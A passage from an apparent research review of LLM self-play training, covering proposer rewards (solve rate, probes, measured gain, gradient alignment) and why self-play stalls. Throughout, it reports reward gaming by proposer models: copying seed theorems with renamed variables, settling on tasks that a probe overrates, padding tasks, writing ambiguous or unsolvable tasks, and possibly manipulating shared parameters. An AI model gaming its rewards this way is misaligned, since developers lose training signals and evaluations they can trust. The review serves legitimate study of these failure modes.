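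When invalid questions earned zero, the share of proposals that passed the filters rose from almost zero to about half during training. When Lu and colleagues changed the reward for invalid questions to −0.1, the share of valid questions collapsed. Their algorithm multiplies each update by the reward itself, without subtracting an average, so a zero leaves the proposer unchanged and a negative reward makes it less likely to repeat what it just wrote. Most of its early questions were invalid, and the penalties made its output more random and even less likely to be valid. Meanwhile, the solver's reward kept rising because it was practising on old questions, so someone watching only that reward would have thought training was going well.

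Training the proposer made a bigger difference here than in several of the earlier experiments. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 44.2 with a frozen proposer and to 49.5 with a trained one. The solver soon answered close to 90 per cent of the frozen proposer's questions correctly, which left it little to learn.

### Chains of linked facts

*CoEvoKG* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a route through a knowledge graph, a network of Wikipedia articles joined by labelled links such as "directed by" or "located in". The proposer chooses one article on the route as the answer and writes a question that requires following at least two links. A filter removes questions that reveal the answer, and a language model checks that each remaining question follows its route, is clear and asks for a single answer.

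They describe the 1 − *s* objective in Lu and colleagues' system as the one "most prone to unsolvable questions or answer leakage". The formula does reward unsolvable questions, but leaked answers lower the reward, so leaks are more likely to come from careless writing.

Li and colleagues replace that reward with one that peaks at a chosen solve rate, which they lower as training goes on. They also give the solver up to 20 per cent more reward for a correct answer if the graph supports the steps of its search, so a lucky guess earns less than a well-supported answer.

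They started from Lu and colleagues' method, which averaged 50.9 over six benchmarks, and added components in stages. Building questions from the graph raised the average to 52.4, the new rewards raised it to 53.5, and saving evidence from successful searches for later questions raised it to 54.1. The first step changed both the source of the questions and the checks on them, and they didn't remove the leak filter or any other check on its own, so the results can't show which of the two changes helped.

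Human-written questions may also have contributed. When none of the questions for a route passes the checks, the system substitutes one from the training portions of existing question sets. These substitutes filled about 40 per cent of the places at first and 25 per cent later. A model trained only on human-written questions averaged 50.1 in the same comparison, so those questions alone can't explain the whole result. However, a mixture could work better than either source alone.

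A route made entirely of true facts can still produce an ambiguous question. Suppose the route leads from a city to a director born there and then to one of her films. If the proposer asks for a film by a director born in that city, hundreds of other films may also fit. The checking model compares the question with the route it was built from, so it can easily miss the other answers.

*SearchMaster* (2026) also builds questions from chains of evidence, but it estimates difficulty from the number of different searches in the solver's successful attempts. Failed attempts therefore don't make a question look harder. A proposer could still inflate the estimate by writing questions that require unnecessary searches, although the proposer and solver both lose reward if they open too many pages.

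### Writing the program before the problem

*BenchEvolver* (2026) produces harder programming problems by starting from the solution. It gives a model an existing problem with its reference program, and asks the model to change the program so that the old method no longer works. The model then writes a new problem statement and test inputs, and the system runs the new program to get the expected outputs.

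The system keeps a new problem if a group of target models fails it more often than the original problem. It gives the proposer a record of what worked, but doesn't train it on a reward. Selecting problems this way still favours faulty ones, for the same reason a difficulty reward does.

The new program passes its own tests, so the problem has a solution. But the problem statement can leave out something the program assumes. Suppose the problem is to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to a given total. For the list 2, 2, 2 and the total 4, the answer is three if you count pairs of positions and one if you count distinct pairs of values. If the reference program counts distinct pairs of values and the statement doesn't mention this, a solver that counts pairs of positions fails the hidden tests. Running the reference program again wouldn't expose the omission, because the expected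 outputs came from that program.

*BenchEvolver* looks for such gaps with models that see only the statement. For programming contests, one model writes a simple program that tries every possibility, and another works out the answers to the public examples. If their results differ from the reference program's, the statement may be incomplete. The check misses a gap if the models make the same unstated assumption as the proposer, which is more likely when one model plays every role.

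GPT-5.4-mini proposed problems by writing the program first and keeping a record of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.7, the judge, rated 97.7 per cent of the accepted problems valid. The figure was 86.2 per cent without the record and 79.3 per cent for a version that wrote the statement first. Keeping a record of past mistakes may therefore matter as much as the order of writing. The judge could also miss an omission in a problem by filling in the missing detail itself.

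The new problems also helped with training. Training gpt-oss-20b on its own modified problems together with the originals raised its scores on two sets of held-out problems by 8.7 and 8.3 percentage points. The reported comparison implies that training on the originals alone raised them by about 5.1 and 6.2 points.

### Carrying out the task before setting it

The proposer in *Explorer-Zero* works in simulated homes, science laboratories and phone apps. It explores, declares a task and then carries it out. It can mark subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state of the environment after each one and at the end. The solver starts from the same initial state with only the written description. It earns full reward if it reaches the final state. Otherwise, its reward is the share of marked subtasks it completed.

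This extends the guarantee from Plappert and colleagues' robot goals to tasks described in words. The saved subtasks also let the solver learn from a task even when every attempt fails. If one failed attempt completes two subtasks and another completes none, the update can favour the first.

The description is again the weak point. Suppose a phone has two contacts called Ana, and the proposer sends a photo to one of them. It then writes, "Send the photo to Ana." The task is possible, since the proposer has just done it, but the solver has to guess which Ana. Like Huang and colleagues' reward, the difficulty reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, so the proposer gets as much reward for this ambiguous task as for a genuine one of the same difficulty.

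The validity filter wouldn't catch it. The filter checks that every app and object in the description appears in the proposer's actions, but not that the description mentions everything that mattered in those actions.

The proposer also earns a bonus for each subtask and for using different types of action. To prevent padding, the system treats two subtasks as duplicates if they record the same change and their descriptions share more than 60 per cent of their words. But "put the mug in the fridge" and "place the mug inside the fridge" share only three of seven different words, or 43 per cent. A proposer could record the same change twice in slightly different words and collect the bonus twice. *Explorer-Zero* doesn't describe this happening. It reports that the subtask bonus encouraged relevant combinations of steps and that the gains were largest on tasks with several dependent operations,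 which suggests that padding did not dominate.

On the phone apps, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 59.67 per cent of the test tasks after this training, compared with 62.65 per cent after training on human-written tasks. Its score after this training was 7.74 points higher than with Self-Challenging, the best competing self-play method. Self-Challenging uses a fixed proposer and doesn't reward the solver for subtasks, so the difference can't be attributed solely to carrying out the tasks.

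### Keeping human examples in the prompt

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* (2025) uses a weaker anchor than a document, program or simulated world. Its method, R-Few, gives the proposer a small set of human examples to limit how far its tasks drift.

The examples can influence the topic and style of a new task, but they don't guarantee that the task has an answer. A proposer can imitate a sound geometry problem but leave out a length needed to solve it. Examples also don't prevent padding, since a proposer can make the calculations longer without changing the topic.

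A fixed set of human examples is more useful against the drift that Chen, Wang and colleagues saw, where bad questions served as models for new ones, because the set can't deteriorate in this way. Bailey and colleagues' target theorems also seem to have kept their proposer's tasks relevant, but the solver still had to learn to solve those theorems. A few examples that are already solved give a proposer much less information about what the solver needs to learn next.

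## Do better measures than the solve rate resist gaming?

A task can come from a sound source, pass every validity check and still earn its reward for the wrong reason, because the reward counts the solver's failures whatever their cause. Bailey and colleagues' Guide corrects part of this problem by rating relevance, and the regret reward corrects part of it by using a rival solver. Other developers have stopped basing the reward on the solver's attempts at each new task. Some train a small classifier to predict which tasks will be useful, some measure how much the solver improves after practising on them, and others estimate that improvement from the direction in which a task would move the solver's parameters.

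### A predictor trained on past attempts

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to save compute. One attempt at repairing a real software project can take tens of minutes, and a solve rate needs several attempts per task. They therefore run the solver on one large batch of tasks before the proposer's training begins, and train a predictor on the results.

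Wolf and colleagues' Python experiments adapt a type of puzzle from Zhao and colleagues, in which the solver reconstructs a program from a message and five of ten input-output pairs. The solver attempts each task eight times, and a task counts as useful if one, two or three attempts succeed. For a solver with 3 billion parameters, Wolf and colleagues collected 1,765 useful tasks and 1,765 others.

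They then gave each task to a frozen copy of the untrained proposer and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. The predictor, called a probe, is a small classifier that learns to recognise useful tasks from these numbers. During the proposer's training, its reward is

- −0.2 for an invalid task
- the probe's raw score for a valid one, which is higher the more likely the probe considers the task to be useful.

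The solver makes no further attempts. The probe reads a frozen model, so the proposer can change the score only by changing the text of the task.

The probe is a weak predictor. Its accuracy on held-out tasks, averaged over useful and useless ones, was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training the proposer on the probe's scores still doubled the share of useful tasks from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent, as measured by fresh attempts by the real solver. A proposer trained on live attempts reached only 14.0 per cent and needed 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 to train the probe. The probe may have worked better because it gives each task a graded score, while the live reward only distinguishes useful tasks from the rest.

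The proposer also settled on sorting tasks, which made up about 74 per cent of its proposals after training. If a probe overrates sorting tasks even slightly, they score above average and the update makes them more common. A live solver would have lowered the reward for sorting tasks that turned out to be too easy or too hard, but the probe kept giving them the same scores.

| Reward | Useful tasks | Valid tasks | Share of most common topic |
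|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained proposer) | 10.1% | 66.5% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 69% |
| Auxiliary probe alone | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% of valid tasks |
| Lower score of original and auxiliary probe | 15.3% | 84.0% | 32% |

Wolf and colleagues trained the auxiliary probe to correct the original probe's mistakes. Its positive examples were the useful tasks from the original collection. Its negative examples were tasks that the original probe had wrongly scored as useful and valid tasks from the overused family.

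When the auxiliary probe supplied the whole reward, the proposer switched from sorting to very easy string puzzles. The solver was right in all eight attempts on 88.6 per cent of all proposals. The auxiliary probe had learned to distinguish useful tasks from the first probe's mistakes. Its negative examples may have included few trivial string puzzles, which would help explain why it rewarded them.

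Using both probes worked better. A valid task earned the lower of its two scores, so it had to score well on both. Topics were about as varied as before training, and 15.3 per cent of tasks were useful, which preserved roughly half of the gain from the original probe. In another version, 13.7 per cent were useful and the most common topic made up 41 per cent. Each version had only one training run, and neither run shows whether the proposer would eventually find tasks that score too high on both probes.

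The probe also has the same weaknesses as the solve rate, because it learns from labels based on solve rates. Wolf and colleagues show one of the trained proposer's successes, a function that sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last one. The last total is just the sum of the list, as noted in the task's message, so the sorting and running totals are padding. The task still counts as useful because the solver got it right in two of eight attempts.

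The labels do help with some faulty tasks. In another printed example, the untrained proposer wrote a function that converts numbers to binary. According to its message, an input of 0 should return a list containing 0, but the function returns an empty list, and 0 is one of the hidden inputs. The solver failed every time, so the task was labelled not useful.

For software repair, a 27-billion-parameter model planted bugs, and the same model usually made three attempts to repair each. After the proposer's training, the share of bugs always repaired fell from 61.4 to 18.4 per cent, and the share never repaired rose from 16.8 to 54.9 per cent. The useful share, repaired in some attempts but not all, rose only from 21.8 to 26.6 per cent. On unfamiliar projects, the useful share doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 per cent, though the first figure represents only six bugs out of 61, and the never-repaired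 share again rose above half. The probe seems to have steered the proposer away from easy bugs without distinguishing well between hard and hopeless ones.

### Training on the tasks and measuring the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, reward the proposer for what developers actually want. With SOAR, their method, every task in a group earns the gain that a copy of the solver makes on reference problems after practising on that group:

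accuracy after training − accuracy before training.

The experiment was meant to help a solver that had stopped learning. It used only the problems from two mathematics collections, MATH and HARP, that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Half were used as training and reference problems, and the other half were kept for the final test. The proposer writes 64 questions with answers, and nothing checks whether the answers are right. A copy of the solver trains on them for ten updates and then attempts 64 reference problems. If the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, the best copy becomes the new solver.

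Under this rule, an impossible or padded task earns nothing unless training on it helps the solver. But the measurement is coarse: one additional correct answer out of 64 adds about 0.016 to the score, so a new solver can replace the old one after an average gain of less than one problem. Sundaram and colleagues therefore train several copies of the solver on each group of tasks and average the results. Useless tasks can also be rewarded when others in their group help the solver. If three questions produce the whole gain, the other 61 receive the same reward. These undeserved rewards average out only as useless questions also appear in unsuccessful groups.

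A solver trained only on the hard MATH problems found a correct answer within 32 attempts for 9.6 per cent of the test problems. Adding SOAR's questions to the training raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while quadrupling the attempts at the hard problems during training raised it by 2.8. On HARP, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three proposers with a solve-rate reward that favoured moderate difficulty. Some produced good practice material, but the questions from one led to little or no progress on any of the collections. All three produced less varied questions than SOAR's proposers. The estimated number of distinct ideas in 128 questions was 34.9 for the untrained proposer, between 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's proposers, and 10.8 for those trained on the solve rate. Three training runs are too few to establish how often such a reward fails. On a third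 collection, OlympiadBench, one of SOAR's two question sets did no better than the questions from the solve-rate proposers.

Many of the questions behind SOAR's gains were flawed. A Claude model judged that 63 per cent were well posed and 32.8 per cent had a fully correct solution. One question asks for the value of *x* "for the equation" *f*(*x*) = (*x*² + 1)/(*x* − 1) and gives the answer 2, but *f*(*x*) is not set equal to any value, so there is nothing to solve. Questions from the solve-rate proposers had correct solutions more often, 55 per cent of the time, but improved the solver less. Sundaram and colleagues think this was probably because the questions were less varied.

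This seems to conflict with *Questioning the Questions*, where repairing invalid questions restored most of the benefit of training. But SOAR's solver almost never succeeded at its target problems, so it could learn something even from a flawed question that prompted the right kind of reasoning. The solver also trained on at most a few hundred generated questions, along with real problems that had correct answers. Wrong answers may do more harm in a long self-play run where they make up much of the training data.

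Measured improvement can still mislead if the test is badly chosen. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models on the progress of a simulated student, and found that this reward favours teaching over giving answers only if learning is measured in the right way. SOAR's proposer might supply the answers to the reference problems if it could see them. Sundaram and colleagues never show it those problems, and their final test uses different ones. They also removed example questions from its prompt because the proposer often copied them in early trials.

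A proposer could also teach the solver a shortcut. Ye and colleagues' solver got 2.4 per cent of competition problems right by answering 1 to almost everything, and SOAR would adopt a new solver for a gain of that size. But a solver that always gives the same answer can't benefit from making 32 attempts, so this shortcut can't explain SOAR's gains. Sundaram and colleagues report no exploit of their reward.

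The main obstacle to using SOAR is its cost. SOAR also performed badly when *CompassPlay* reimplemented it. After 20 steps, the model's coding average had fallen from 46.6 to 42.2 per cent and its mathematics average from 40.5 to 33.2. This single run is weak evidence against SOAR, because the original ran for up to 200 steps and started from a solver that was stuck, and the reimplementation departed from it in five ways. The run does suggest that the method is hard to transfer to other settings.

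### Estimating the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without training a copy. It uses the solver's loss, which is lower when the solver gives a correct solution a higher probability. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the opposite direction.

Let θ stand for the solver's parameters, *g* for the gradient on a proposed task, and *g*ref for the gradient on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task changes the parameters from θ to θ − η*g*. The reference loss *L* then becomes approximately

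*L*(θ − η*g*) ≈ *L*(θ) − η⟨*g*, *g*ref⟩.

The inner product ⟨*g*, *g*ref⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on the task lowers the reference loss by about η⟨*g*, *g*ref⟩. This first-order approximation treats the loss as having a constant slope over the length of the step.

Suppose a solver has only two parameters, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, and its reference loss is (*a*² + *b*²)/2. The reference gradient is (3, 4), and the loss is 12.5. The table shows how four invented tasks would change this loss with η = 0.01.

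| Task | Gradient | Inner product | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant skill | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.96 |
| Partly relevant, long gradient | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated skill | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Harmful habit | (−3, −4) | −25 | −0.25 | −0.251 | −1 |

The inner product puts the partly relevant task first because its gradient is long. A proposer could raise that score by writing tasks with large gradients, even if they didn't point in a better direction. *CompassPlay* therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients and uses the cosine of the angle between them:

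reward = ⟨*g*, *g*ref⟩ / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*ref‖).

A task earns this reward only if the solver gets it right in some but not all of its eight attempts.

In a comparison with one run each, the cosine outperformed the inner product by 2.3 percentage points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics over the last quarter of training. But the inner product led in mathematics until around step 160 of 200, so it would have scored higher there in a shorter experiment.

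The approximation is also indirect, because it assumes that the solver learns by imitating a correct solution, whereas the solver learns by reinforcement. *CompassPlay* tried gradients based on reinforcement learning, but they performed worse with the same amount of compute. Using them for both the tasks and the reference problems increased the compute for 200 steps from 93 to 161 GPU-hours.

### Gains over the difficulty reward

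In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model is both proposer and solver, and it writes the same kinds of Python puzzles as Zhao and colleagues' system. The reference gradient comes from 32 mathematics problems with written solutions, which the proposer never sees.

| Training | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues' difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
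| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The gains over the difficulty reward are 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, averaged over three runs of each method. The coding gain is large compared with the variation between runs. The mathematics gain is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it.

In mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than training the solver alone, although the solver-only version was run just once. Gradient alignment had information about mathematics from 32 solutions that the difficulty reward lacked, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of its formula from the benefit of those solutions.

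Computing the gradients makes each step about a third slower. When *CompassPlay* compared the methods after 69 GPU-hours each, the gradient-based reward had a smaller lead of 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead in both.

### A copy of the seed points the right way

*CompassPlay* also tried gradient alignment on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 Lean theorems, where the proposer found an exploit. The proposer starts from a seed, a theorem that the solver has already proved, and writes a new theorem. There are no outside solutions, so the reference gradient comes from the solver's proof of the seed.

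A gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, which is the highest possible value, so the proposer can earn nearly the maximum by copying the seed and renaming its variables. For example, it can turn "if *a* < *b* then *a* + 1 < *b* + 1" into "if *x* < *y* then *x* + 1 < *y* + 1". Almost the same proof works for both, so their gradients are almost the same. The copy also passes the difficulty requirement if the solver proves it only some of the time.

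An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5 per cent of the alignment-trained proposer's eligible theorems were identical to their seeds except for names and spacing. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of its eligible proposals were near-copies. With the difficulty reward, which gives no credit for resemblance, the share of near-copies was below 1 per cent by iteration 40.

*CompassPlay* therefore multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

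reward = cosine × (1 − *J*).

*J* is the number of distinct words and symbols that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. An identical theorem has *J* = 1 and earns no reward. Between iterations 60 and 150, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent.

The factor doesn't entirely remove the incentive to copy short theorems. The two versions above share five of their nine distinct words and symbols ("if", "then", <, + and 1), so *J* is 0.56. With a cosine of 0.98, the renamed copy earns 0.43, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a *J* of 0.2 earns 0.32. Such copying didn't become a serious problem in the period that *CompassPlay* audited. At iteration 40, only 1.0 per cent of eligible proposals were pure renamings, though the audit would miss a copy that restates the seed in a different logical form.

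With the novelty factor, the solver needed 93 iterations to prove as many targets as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, which saved 40 per cent of the GPU-hours. The difference in theorems proved after 150 iterations was much smaller, 2,031 against 2,010, because progress had become so slow by then that even a small lead took many iterations to gain. Each method was also run only once.

The copying did less damage than its frequency suggests. Averaged over checkpoints from iteration 15 to 115, the version that mostly copied had proved 3.1 more targets than the version with the difficulty reward, and the version with the novelty factor had proved 13.6 more. The version rewarded for novelty alone had proved 7.9 fewer. Copies may have been tolerable because the solver also attempted the unsolved targets in every iteration. The solver also still gets practice from a renamed theorem that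 it proves only some of the time.

### Gradient alignment for software repair

Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, use a similar reward for planted bugs:

reward = *V* × cosine.

*V* is 1 for a bug that passes their checks and 0 otherwise. The reference gradient comes from eight attempts at each of 100 trusted repair tasks. Unlike *CompassPlay*, they compute it from reinforcement learning, so it needs no written solutions. The proposer works from a code project, evidence of the solver's past results, and a description of a weakness that another model found in the solver's earlier attempts.

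They compared several rewards on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 42.6 per cent before training.

| Proposer's reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 − *s* | 47.4% |
| Peak at one half (Huang and colleagues) | 48.2% |
| The bell-shaped reward from *SPICE* | 48.8% |
| Gradient alignment | 50.4% |
| Gradient alignment × a preference for moderate difficulty | 50.6% |

The lead over the *SPICE* reward is eight problems out of 500, or 1.6 percentage points, which is less than the noise of about 2 points that Wei and colleagues describe for this test. Removing the descriptions of the solver's weaknesses lowered the score by 4.2 points, more than any change of reward did. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward 1 − *s* to Zhao and colleagues but leave out its cut-off, so the comparison may understate how well the original reward would do.

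They also inspected the tasks, which gives more direct evidence about gaming. The *SPICE* reward often selected bugs that depended on obscure details of software libraries and that the solver occasionally fixed by luck. Gradient alignment favoured common mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early or passing arguments in the wrong order. Lucky fixes can give a task a good solve rate, but learning from them is unlikely to help the solver with the reference tasks.

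Gradient alignment took only about 8 per cent of training time here, because repair attempts are so slow that a few extra gradients add little time. The reference direction was still imprecise. Two independent estimates from the same 100 tasks had a correlation of 0.61, and with 20 tasks the correlation was 0.34 and the final score 1.2 points lower. The direction also goes out of date. When Xiao and colleagues computed it once instead of in each of the three rounds, the score fell by 1.4 points.

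### What the proposer can see and influence

The proposer copied its seeds only where it could see the problem that defined its reward. Hiding the reference problems is therefore an obvious precaution, but it isn't enough. In the sorting tasks, Wolf and colleagues' proposer never saw the probe or its training examples, yet it found from the rewards alone what the probe overrated.

| Reward | What the proposer sees | How it could raise the reward without better tasks | Exploit observed |
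|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (Wolf and colleagues) | Instructions and example tasks | Write text that the frozen probe overrates | About 74% sorting tasks |
| Measured gain (Sundaram and colleagues) | The same instructions every time | Teach a shortcut that works on the reference problems, or benefit from better tasks in the same group | None reported |
| Gradient alignment in coding (*CompassPlay*) | Its own past tasks | Imitate superficial features of the reference solutions | None reported |
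| Gradient alignment in Lean (*CompassPlay*) | The seed that defines the reference | Copy the seed | 96% near-copies |
| Gradient alignment in software (Xiao and colleagues) | A project, a weakness and past results | Repeat a few bug types that are common in the reference tasks | None reported |

The probe is the easiest of these to exploit because it scores only the text, and its errors stay the same throughout training. A measured gain depends on what happens when the solver practises, so a task can't score well merely by looking useful. Gradient alignment falls between the two because it uses the current solver and a verified solution, but predicts the effect of a training step instead of taking it.

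A proposer could also game a measure by changing the model used to compute it, if the two share parameters. Wolf and colleagues froze the model behind their probe so that the proposer couldn't change the probe's readings of its tasks. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiment and in Xiao and colleagues' system, the same model proposes and solves, so an update to the proposer also changes the gradients that determine its next rewards. Neither paper reports that the model exploited this.

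The absence of reported exploits in the coding experiment is also weak evidence. The experiment ran for 200 steps, with 192 proposals per step and eight attempts at each, so it made roughly 300,000 attempts to estimate solve rates. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the surge in provable theorems came only after millions of attempts. *CompassPlay* measured copying in Lean, but for coding it reports only benchmark scores, which wouldn't reveal a gradual drift in the proposed tasks.

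## Is reward gaming the reason self-play stalls?

Bailey and colleagues argue that earlier self-play methods stop improving because the proposer, over a long run, learns to exploit a reward based only on the solve rate. The disjunctions in their Lean experiment show that this can happen. But self-play can also stall without any exploit, and at least three other explanations have some support and make different predictions.

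| Explanation | Proposer's reward | Tasks and answers |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer games its reward | Stays high or rises | Tasks keep meeting the reward's criteria but teach less |
| The solver becomes too predictable | Falls towards zero | Solve rates pile up at 0 and 1 |
| The loop runs out of new information | Could rise or fall | Each round's tasks resemble those of the round before |
| The starting model sets the limit | Could rise or fall | The solver finds familiar solutions more reliably but no new ones |

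The explanations can overlap. A proposer that has settled on one exploit, for example, will also write much the same tasks in every round.

### A solver that always gives the same answer

Bailey and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed how their solver learned. In one run they used CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same theorem. The Guide still scored the proposer's theorems. Training then failed in several steps:

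1. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, dropped quickly, until it wrote almost the same proof every time.
2. Eight nearly identical attempts at a theorem tend to succeed or fail together, so solve rates gathered at 0 and 1.
3. The proposer's reward is zero at both ends, so it earned nothing.
4. Because nearly all its theorems earned the same, training had no reason to favour one over another, and the proposer didn't learn.
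5. The solver learned nothing from these theorems either, since CISPO gives no weight to attempts that all have the same result.

If the solver proves a theorem half of the time, 99 per cent of sets of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. If it proves the theorem 99 per cent of the time, or 1 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of sets will contain both.

The projected share of targets proved was "essentially identical" to that of CISPO without a proposer. This proposer had almost no reward to game, although the flat curve alone might lead someone to suspect gaming.

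With the usual training method, the solver's entropy stayed stable. Bailey and colleagues think the proposer's theorems helped by keeping the solver's answers varied, which in turn gave the proposer something to learn from. They suggest fixing CISPO with a bonus for varied output or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they don't report trying either. Such a run would be a useful test because the two methods differ in more than their effect on entropy. For example, the learning rate was three times as high for the usual method.

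### Has the loop run out of new information?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the tasks, answers and marks in a closed loop all come from what one model already contains. Progress is still possible because a proposer can easily write tasks that are hard to solve, just as multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. But they claim that progress lasts only while each round's tasks contain more learnable information than the last.

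They estimate this with a quantity called epiplexity. They train a model to predict the text of the tasks, add up its prediction errors on each piece of text when it first sees it, and subtract the trained model's errors on the same text. Copies of a single task give a low value because there is little to learn. Random digits should also give a low value, because they stay unpredictable. Tasks that share a pattern which takes some time to learn give a high value.

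Liu and colleagues set three requirements for lasting progress. Improvements in the solver must carry over to the proposer and verifier, the model must gain capacity through more parameters or longer reasoning, and the system must look for outside information that suits its current level. They examined the diagnosis in experiments but didn't test whether a system that meets all three would keep improving.

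In the main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds with Zhao and colleagues' method. The solver's reward mostly rose, while epiplexity fluctuated. They take this as evidence that the reward can rise even when the tasks aren't improving.

The jumps may come from the measurement rather than the tasks, though. For puzzles in which the solver has to write a program, five of the nine values lie between 75.7 and 77.2 thousand bits, and the other four between 458.9 and 474.3 thousand. The model reads the tasks several times, and Liu and colleagues take epiplexity from whichever pass gives the shortest overall description of the data. A tiny change could move the choice to a different pass and multiply the result by about six. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and describe their experiments as small-scale.

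In at least one case, the rewards from the same experiment are evidence against gaming, because the proposer was failing to earn its reward. Liu and colleagues write that rewards rose for all three puzzle types, but their figures show that the proposer's reward fell for one of them. When the solver had to find an input that produced a known output, its reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941 and the proposer's fell from −0.152 to −0.458. Under the method's usual penalties, a valid task can't earn less than zero and an invalid one can't lose more than 1, so at least 45.8 per cent of the final proposals must have been invalid or badly formatted.

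Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the decline for longer in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, running *R-Zero* for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. To measure novelty, they trained a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then checked how much harder the next round's were to predict. The difference fell to about zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4.

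| Round | Single attempts correct | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the end, the solver had become less reliable and found fewer different solutions. Other common warning signs, namely the spread of rewards, the model's entropy and two measures of variety in wording, fluctuated but did not show the decline. Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to answer formatting, because this test accepted only exact matches with the reference answer. The untrained model scores about 68 per cent on MATH problems in the paper's main comparison, so the strict marking apparently rejects many correct answers.

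Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and decline with other methods, including STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, and SPIN, which trains a model to distinguish human text from its own. In their standard form, neither has a proposer with a difficulty reward, so gaming of that reward can't explain these declines.

However, a lack of novelty doesn't rule out gaming in systems that do have such a proposer. A proposer that has found an exploit may keep writing the same kind of task, which would reduce measured novelty to zero. Useless tasks can also score high on novelty, because random text is hard to predict. Stopping when novelty ran out raised the average mathematics score from 50.2 to 52.5, but stopping early would help regardless of what caused the decline.

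### Repetition that word counts miss

*R-Diverse* (2026) uses the term "Diversity Illusion" for questions that are worded differently but exercise the same skills. *R-Zero*'s repetition penalty misses this kind of repetition. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in a slightly modified version of *R-Zero*. Most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second of five rounds, while a standard measure of overlap in wording stayed flat.

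Dineen and colleagues think the proposer settles on a few templates that satisfy its reward. Their figures fit at least as well with the explanation that the proposer no longer matches its questions to the solver's ability. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the solver's average accuracy on the questions, as judged by agreement among its own answers, rose from 0.71 to 0.92 in one round. The proposer gets no reward for questions on which this accuracy is above 0.7. By the fifth round, only 6.4 per cent of questions fell within the rewarded range, which is hard to reconcile with successful gaming.

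Their remedy blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, chosen anew for each batch, so the proposer can't rely on fixed phrases. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8. The 4-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 38.3 to 36.5 with the same setting, but rose to 39.3 when they blocked only 15 per cent. Since the reward stayed the same, these results suggest that repetition was limiting at least the larger model.

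### Does the starting model set the limit?

Self-play might only make a solver more reliable at what it could already do. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters before and after training with Zhao and colleagues' method. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but with many attempts the untrained models did slightly better, by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. This fits the idea that training mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce with more attempts.

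They also argue mathematically that self-play has a limit. Training can reward only answers that the solver produces, so a solution with zero probability will never become more likely. But language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability. For very unlikely solutions, the argument shows only that their combined probability can't grow by more than a fixed factor in each update. If that factor were 1.1, their combined probability could still grow about 190-million-fold over 200 updates, so the argument doesn't establish a practical ceiling.

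Bailey and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can stop well short of what a model can learn. It never proved 1,346 of their target theorems, but self-play with the same starting model eventually proved almost 10 per cent of these. The comparison favours self-play, because it had about 8 million attempts in total against 4 million for ordinary reinforcement learning, and because the researchers chose theorems that the other method had failed to prove. Even so, the starting model could evidently learn to prove more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to.

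Chae and colleagues also checked whether the proposer had run out of difficult questions. They took 800 output-prediction questions from different stages of training and had the trained and untrained 7-billion-parameter models answer each one eight times. The models solved later questions less often and gave longer answers to them. The proposer was therefore still making questions harder, though padding them would have the same effect.

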